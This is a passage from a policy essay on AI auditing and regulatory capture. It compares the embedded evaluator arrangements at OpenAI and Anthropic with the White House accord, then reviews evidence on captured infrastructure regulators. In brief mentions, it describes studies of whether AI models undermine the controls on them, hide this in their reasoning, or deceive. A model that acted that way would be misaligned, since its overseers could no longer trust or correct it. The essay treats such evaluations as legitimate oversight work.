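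OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may set its own priorities within that run.

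Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, including that of at least one model OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and supplies the computing power, but pays no fee. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

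OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that are not on public release. The second restriction is a serious drawback, because the case for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst problems arise before release. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers will see them but the public and the government may not.

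*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may not demand that a finding be cut merely because it is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

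Goodfire's work is hard to call an audit, because it will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make the models safer, but a rule that counted any outside expert inside a company as an auditor would also count Goodfire.

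### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

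The table compares the accord with the other arrangements on the eight decisions.

| Decision | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whole company, four kinds of risk | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | A separate, limited question for each | Not in the reported terms |
| Access | Deep, and greater at higher levels | Close to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff | Not in the reported terms |
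| Standard | Company policies, law and best practice | METR's own judgement of risk | Claims and questions agreed with OpenAI | Minimum for internal controls due 31 January 2027 |
| Who selects | Company, on terms meant to prevent shopping around | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff | Company |
| Who pays | Open; alternatives to the company wanted | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and offices | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing power | Company hires the auditor |
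| Who sees the report | Summary for the public; full text for the board and sometimes regulators | Public, after Anthropic's redactions | Public, after redactions; Transluce's full text goes to a board committee | Not in the reported terms |
| Who checks the auditor | Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" | No outside body | No outside body | Not in the reported terms |
| Liability | Loss of accreditation; protection for good faith | No special rule | No special rule | Not in the reported terms |

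The order of the deadlines favours the companies because they can sign contracts with auditors in December, including terms on scope and publication, before the minimum standards exist. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already presents its four pilots as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. If that is accepted, a six-week review whose results are only partly public would count as outside auditing.

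The terms of these contracts could outlast the accord. When an authority in Illinois, Brazil or Washington has to define "audit", its staff will look for working examples, and developers will be able to offer several that credible evaluators recommend. It would be sensible to copy the parts on access, since METR and Apollo Research have negotiated more access than most officials would have known to ask for. But copying the parts on selection would write into law the control over choosing auditors that developers now have by contract.

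Anthropic redacted evidence to keep it from competitors, but that is no reason to keep it from a regulator bound to secrecy. An authority could therefore require auditors to give it the full text and let the developer redact only the public version, with a note of what is missing. Its staff would also need time to read the full text. Brazil's mining agency, for example, would have struggled to do much with better reports.

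## Testing whether the regulator has been captured

An authority with its own income, a public register of meetings and a lottery for assigning auditors can still end up favouring the companies it regulates. A legislative committee, national audit office or newspaper that suspects this can base most of its test on Carpenter and Moss's three conditions for proving capture: a public-interest benchmark, a shift away from it, and industry action that caused the shift. It also has to rule out other explanations, because regulators write bad rules for many reasons.

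### A procedure for an overseer

The overseer should write down the benchmark before studying the decision, because almost any rule can look like a betrayal to someone who picks the standard afterwards. The benchmark must be specific enough for a rule to clearly fail it, such as "an auditor should be able to find a serious fault that the developer has not disclosed" rather than "audits should protect the public". A statute that lists factors is the best source. If the statute mentions only "high-risk" systems, the overseer can use the benchmark that staff wrote before they met any company, provided the authority took Wagner's advice and wrote one.

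Unlike an old regulator, a new authority has no earlier policy from which to measure a shift, and companies may have influenced its first rule before anyone published a draft. The overseer therefore has to compare the rule with the benchmark and with every option the staff considered. It also has to examine how the authority applies the rule, because the authority can weaken it without changing the text, by issuing guidance, granting waivers or failing to punish breaches.

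To show that a company caused a rule change, the overseer needs to know that the company asked for it before the staff adopted it, and that the request changed the decision-makers' minds. Strong evidence would be a staff memo that recommends giving auditors access to a model's inner workings, followed by a visit from the developer and then a memo that drops the access without citing new evidence. A match between a company's request and the final rule is much weaker evidence, since the staff may have already planned the change.

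Honest agreement, incompetence and political interference can each produce a rule that companies like, but they leave different evidence. If the staff honestly agreed with a developer, experts with no stake in the matter should find the reasons sound, and the authority should have refused the same developer when its evidence was poor. An incompetent authority makes mistakes that hurt companies as well as ones that help them. Brazil's data protection authority fell behind on its advice for religious organisations as well as its rules on AI, which suggests a general lack of capacity. Interference usually leaves letters from ministers, dismissals or budget freezes close to the date of the decision. But if a minister intervened because a developer asked, the developer still caused the shift.

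| Step | Records the overseer needs | Can the public see them? |
|---|---|---|
| State the benchmark | Statute; first staff draft; impact assessment with every option | Yes, if the authority publishes the last two |
| Show a shift | All dated versions of the rule; guidance; waivers; enforcement decisions | Mostly; waivers and rulings on single products often stay private |
| Show industry action | Meeting register; comments; staff memos before and after each contact | Comments and some meetings; rarely the memos |
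| Rule out honest agreement | Outside expert reviews; requests the authority refused; test results | Partly; developers hold most test results |
| Rule out incompetence | Vacancies; progress of unrelated rules; errors that hurt companies | Mostly |
| Rule out interference | Ministers' letters and diaries; dates of dismissals and budget cuts | Partly; the government holds the letters |

### Renegotiated concessions

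Research on Latin American regulators rarely follows a single decision through these steps. It mostly compares results in places with and without a regulator. The best-known work concerns concessions, under which a company runs a road or water system, usually for 20 to 30 years, and then returns it to the state. Once the company has won and the other bidders have gone, it can press for higher prices or lighter obligations. Renegotiation is therefore a rough measure of whether anyone can refuse a company's demands, although some of it is legitimate, for instance after a currency collapse.

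Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2002), in *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America*, started from a World Bank data set of nearly 1,000 projects awarded from 1989 to 2000. They studied the 307 water and transport concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico for which they knew whether and when a renegotiation had taken place. There had been 162 renegotiations by 2000. Companies started 53, governments started 94, and both sides asked for the other 15.

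In their model, a company signs the contract before it knows whether its costs will be low or high. If they turn out high, the company loses money and tries to reopen the contract, and it gets its chance only if enforcement fails. The probability of renegotiation is

(1 − ν − ε) × (1 − θπ(x))

where 1 − ν is the chance that the company has high costs, ε is an economic shock (positive in good times), π(x) is the chance that spending x on enforcement makes the contract hold, and θ is the quality of the country's institutions. Suppose half of all companies have high costs, there is no shock and enforcement works 60 per cent of the time. The chance of renegotiation is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Raising enforcement to 80 per cent would halve it. The equation has no separate term for a regulator, but the researchers expected one to write better contracts and make it easier for a government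 to refuse.

The data on company-led renegotiations fit this expectation. After allowing for economic growth, elections, the quality of the bureaucracy, the sector and the contract's age, a regulator's presence at the start of a concession greatly lowered the estimated chance that the company would later reopen it. The coefficient was −1.29 in a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. A contract with a 10 per cent chance of renegotiation in a given year without a regulator would have a chance of about 0.5 per cent with one. In his 2004 World Bank book, *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, Guasch put the effect at 20 to 40 per cent, the largest of any factor he listed.

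A follow-up, Guasch, Laffont and Straub's *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (2006), studied renegotiations that governments started. Its model added elections, after which a new government might improve an inefficient contract or just take back the company's profit. In the data, 79 per cent of these renegotiations came after the first national election during the contract. The paper's counts imply that governments reopened 19 per cent of the concessions that had a regulator from the start and 46 per cent of the others.

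Most of that gap disappears once the regressions control for other differences. The researchers describe the regulator's effect as negative and significant most of the time, but in their table of basic results it is significantly negative in only one of seven regressions and significantly positive in another. They also found that regulators mattered most in corrupt countries. Their coefficients imply that a regulator reduced government-led renegotiation only where the corruption index was below about 2.7 (higher scores mean less corruption). The sample average was 2.94, so the estimate implies that a regulator increased such renegotiation in an average country.

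### Why the contract evidence is hard to read

A country that sets up a regulator before handing over its roads is probably better organised in other ways, and might have written and enforced better contracts even without the regulator. The researchers partly addressed this problem by controlling for corruption and the quality of the bureaucracy. In one check on the company-led results, they replaced these measures with a separate term for each country, which removes any permanent difference between countries. The main results held.

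The researchers also worried that the parties choose contract clauses according to the risks they foresee. In the follow-up, they predicted each clause from how common it was at the time in other countries, reasoning that a company's dealings in Brazil could hardly have affected contracts in Chile. But they applied no such correction to the regulator itself, whose existence the first study called "obviously exogenous", meaning that the risk of renegotiation had not influenced it. This assumption most needs testing if we want to know whether regulators work. In the company-led study, the regulator's effect lost statistical significance in three of the five regressions that corrected for a clause. This could be because regulators work partly by choosing better clauses, as the researchers suggest, or because having a regulator is merely a sign of a well-run state.

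In the follow-up, 57 of the 94 government-led renegotiations took place in Mexico, many of them around the 1995 financial crisis. Of those 57, 38 were in water, where Mexico had no independent national regulator. The study's comparison of contracts with and without a regulator is therefore partly a comparison of Mexico with its neighbours.

The studies also do not show that independence helps. The regulatory body was part of a ministry in 293 of the 306 concessions with information on this point. When Guasch tested autonomy separately, the direction of the effect changed from one regression to another. He still recommends as much autonomy as possible, and blames the weak result on how few independent regulators there were and how hard it is to measure independence.

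Guasch and Straub (2009), in *Corruption and concession renegotiations*, found that more corrupt countries had more company-led renegotiations but fewer government-led ones, which makes renegotiation hard to use as a test of capture. One explanation is that officials who share a company's excess profits have little reason to reopen its contract. The parties also renegotiated only about 8 per cent of the concessions that governments had awarded without competitive bidding. Guasch thinks the companies had probably obtained everything they wanted at the outset, though most of these deals were in energy, so the sector may partly explain the low rate. A contract that nobody reopens may therefore reflect a strict regulator or a captured one. Similarly, a developer that never asks an AI authority for a waiver may be complying with a demanding rule or may have helped to write an easy one.

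### Regulators and access to water

*The Role of Independent Regulatory Agencies in Water Access* (Pérez-Urdiales, López-Ruiz and Cunial, 2024), an Inter-American Development Bank study, measured something closer to the public's interest, the share of people who had safely managed water at home. It followed 12 countries from 2000 to 2022 and compared this share before and after a country set up an independent regulator. The study controlled for income, population density, urbanisation, corruption and the previous year's access, and corrected for the bias that this last control introduces in short data sets.

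Access was about 15 per cent higher with a regulator. This is a relative increase, so it would take a country at the sample average from 62 per cent of the population to about 71 per cent. In a second regression, which used the regulator's age, the benefit was greatest at about 21 years. An earlier study of 153 developing countries between 1990 and 2002 found no significant effect, perhaps because the regulators were still young.

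The evidence for the 15 per cent figure is thin. The method estimates the regulator's effect from changes within a country, and by the paper's own list only Honduras (2004) and Ecuador (2014) created a regulator after the first year of the data. Six of the other countries had one throughout and four never did. Taken literally, the model also places the whole nine-point gain in the regulator's first year, which is faster than any regulator could extend the pipes. Access typically changed by less than one point a year. The equations have no term for events that affected all the countries in a given year, so the estimate may include improvements that were happening anyway. The finding about age has the same weakness, because a regulator gets a year older every year, and a general rise in access will look like an effect of the regulator's age.

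The study also tested for interference by asking whether long periods of left-wing or right-wing government changed the regulator's effect, and found no evidence that they did. This test would miss interference by governments of both left and right, as in Argentina, where a Peronist and a libertarian both put the energy regulators under administrators. Even if the 15 per cent estimate were reliable, it would be weak evidence about capture, since a water company can connect more homes and still persuade its regulator to approve excessive prices.

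### Scoring capture by survey

Instead of measuring results, researchers can ask people who know the institutions. Vladimirov and Gálvez (2025), in *The Captured State*, did this for energy and mining in four countries, using a method from the Center for the Study of Democracy, a research institute in Bulgaria. Between April and June 2025 they surveyed 183 people from universities, civil society, business and government. They added Transparency International's index of perceived corruption, the World Justice Project's ratings of the courts, and company and budget data. The scores run from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counts as high risk.

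| Country | Weak institutions | Weak media, courts and administration | Business capture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 50 | 67 | 28 | 63 |
| Mexico | 68 | 71 | 33 | 70 |
| Bolivia | 70 | 82 | 45 | 80 |
| Venezuela | 80 | 92 | 50 | 89 |

The overall scores average 75, but each one lies between the two scores for weak conditions and far above the score for business capture, which averages 39. The overall score therefore measures how easily capture could happen more than how much of it has happened. The assessment also uses "capture" more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. It includes presidents who fill the boards of state oil companies with loyalists and foreign governments that lend on secret terms, and much of what it covers is political interference.

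The survey samples are small, particularly in Mexico, where 28 people answered and each answer moves a percentage by more than three points. The respondents probably read the same newspapers, and the corruption index draws on the opinions of experts and business people, so one widely shared impression can enter the score twice. The section on the survey results describes Argentina's gas and electricity regulators as relatively less vulnerable, but the summary lists them among regulators with limited autonomy that governments often bypass. Government-appointed administrators were running both regulators at the time of the survey.

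The ranking is still believable at the bottom, because documents support it. Venezuela's state oil company, for example, has published no audited accounts since 2016. Expert scores are good for deciding where to look first. An AI authority's overseer could ask the same panel the same questions every year and investigate any sudden change, but a score of 63 or 70 would not establish that the authority had been captured.

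### Applying the procedure to audits and tiers

None of these methods will transfer easily to an AI authority. The concession researchers had 162 renegotiations to study, while an authority might make five important decisions a year, and the harm it exists to prevent may be rare. Suppose a weak audit standard leaves a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year and a strict one would cut it to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a disaster would be 82 per cent under the weak standard and 90 per cent under the strict one. An overseer who saw no disaster in ten years would therefore have almost no evidence about which standard the authority had chosen.

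For audits, the overseer can use planted faults to test a rule without waiting for an accident. Suppose the first draft gave auditors access to a model's inner workings and the final rule let them test it only as a customer would. The overseer could commission 20 models with hidden faults and have separate teams audit them under each version. If auditors found 16 faults under the draft and six under the final rule, the overseer could show that the rule had moved away from the benchmark. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but that matters less when the same models are audited under both versions.

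Neither the test nor any other record would settle whether ten more detections were worth the extra cost and delay to developers. Reasonable people disagree about that. The overseer can report how many detections the public lost and what companies saved, and leave the judgment to the legislature.

The equivalent test for tiers is to check the systems that the rule leaves out. If inspectors examined 60 systems drawn at random from the lower tier and found none that belonged in the higher one, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent did. If they found 12, the line would be in the wrong place, whatever the reason. However, inspectors need a list to sample from. Outsiders have no list of models below a computing threshold, and the EU would lose its list of exempted systems if the Commission dropped the register.

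Public records can usually show that rules shifted the way companies had asked, as with the EU's exemption from the high-risk tier. Showing that the request caused the shift takes staff memos and testimony, which a legislative committee may be able to compel but a newspaper can't. Ruling out that the authority honestly agreed with the companies is harder in AI than it was in electricity, because so many of the experts who could review its reasons have worked for a developer or taken money from one. Reviewers from medicine, aviation or computer security would know less about models, but they could judge whether the reasons supported the rule.

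Given these limits, the proof required should depend on how severe the remedy is. Abolishing an authority or prosecuting someone should require proof of every step. A documented shift and a matching request are enough to justify milder measures, such as publishing the memos, reopening the consultation or having a second team repeat the assessment.

### Early signs that can be counted

An overseer can watch for warning signs of capture long before it could prove capture. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so an unusual figure is only a reason to investigate.

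| What to count | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|
| Share of each side's requests that the final rule adopted | One side argued better |
| Waivers granted and renewed, by company | The rule fits some products badly |
| Options dropped before the draft because of cost figures nobody had verified | Staff were short of time |
| Wrongly placed systems in a random sample of the lower tier | New products have appeared since the rule |
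| Models whose declared computing power is just below the threshold | Developers face similar budgets |
| Months for which the authority has suspended a duty | Technical standards are late |
| Serious audit findings that led to no action, by size of company | Developers fixed the faults promptly |

The share of changes traceable to one side is the most obvious of these figures and the easiest to misread, because it ignores how many requests each side made and how important each change is. Suppose a final rule differs from the draft in 30 places, of which 18 match requests from developers and six match requests from unions and patients' groups. If developers made 120 requests and the other groups made 20, the authority accepted 15 per cent of the developers' requests and 30 per cent of the others', even though three times as many changes match developers' requests. A change that removes auditors'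 access also matters more than a dozen that correct definitions. Two reviewers could rate the importance of each change without knowing who had asked for it, and the overseer could then compare only the major ones.

A new authority has no earlier figures of its own to compare these with. The overseer could compare them with those of other regulators in the same country, or look at how foreign authorities treated the same product. If the EU and South Korea put a hiring program in their upper tier and the authority did not, it should be able to explain the difference. Comparing decisions across countries takes little work because large developers sell the same models in many of them, but similar decisions may only reflect that the authorities listened to the same companies.

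Once companies and officials know what the overseer counts, they will adapt. A trade association could lower its success rate by adding demands it expects to lose, and an authority could replace formal waivers with private advice. The audit office should therefore also pick a few decisions at random each year and apply the whole procedure to each, with access to the memos. Complete files on even three or four decisions a year would also help show whether officials had favoured companies that later hired them, which the studies of Brazilian regulators' careers could not show.
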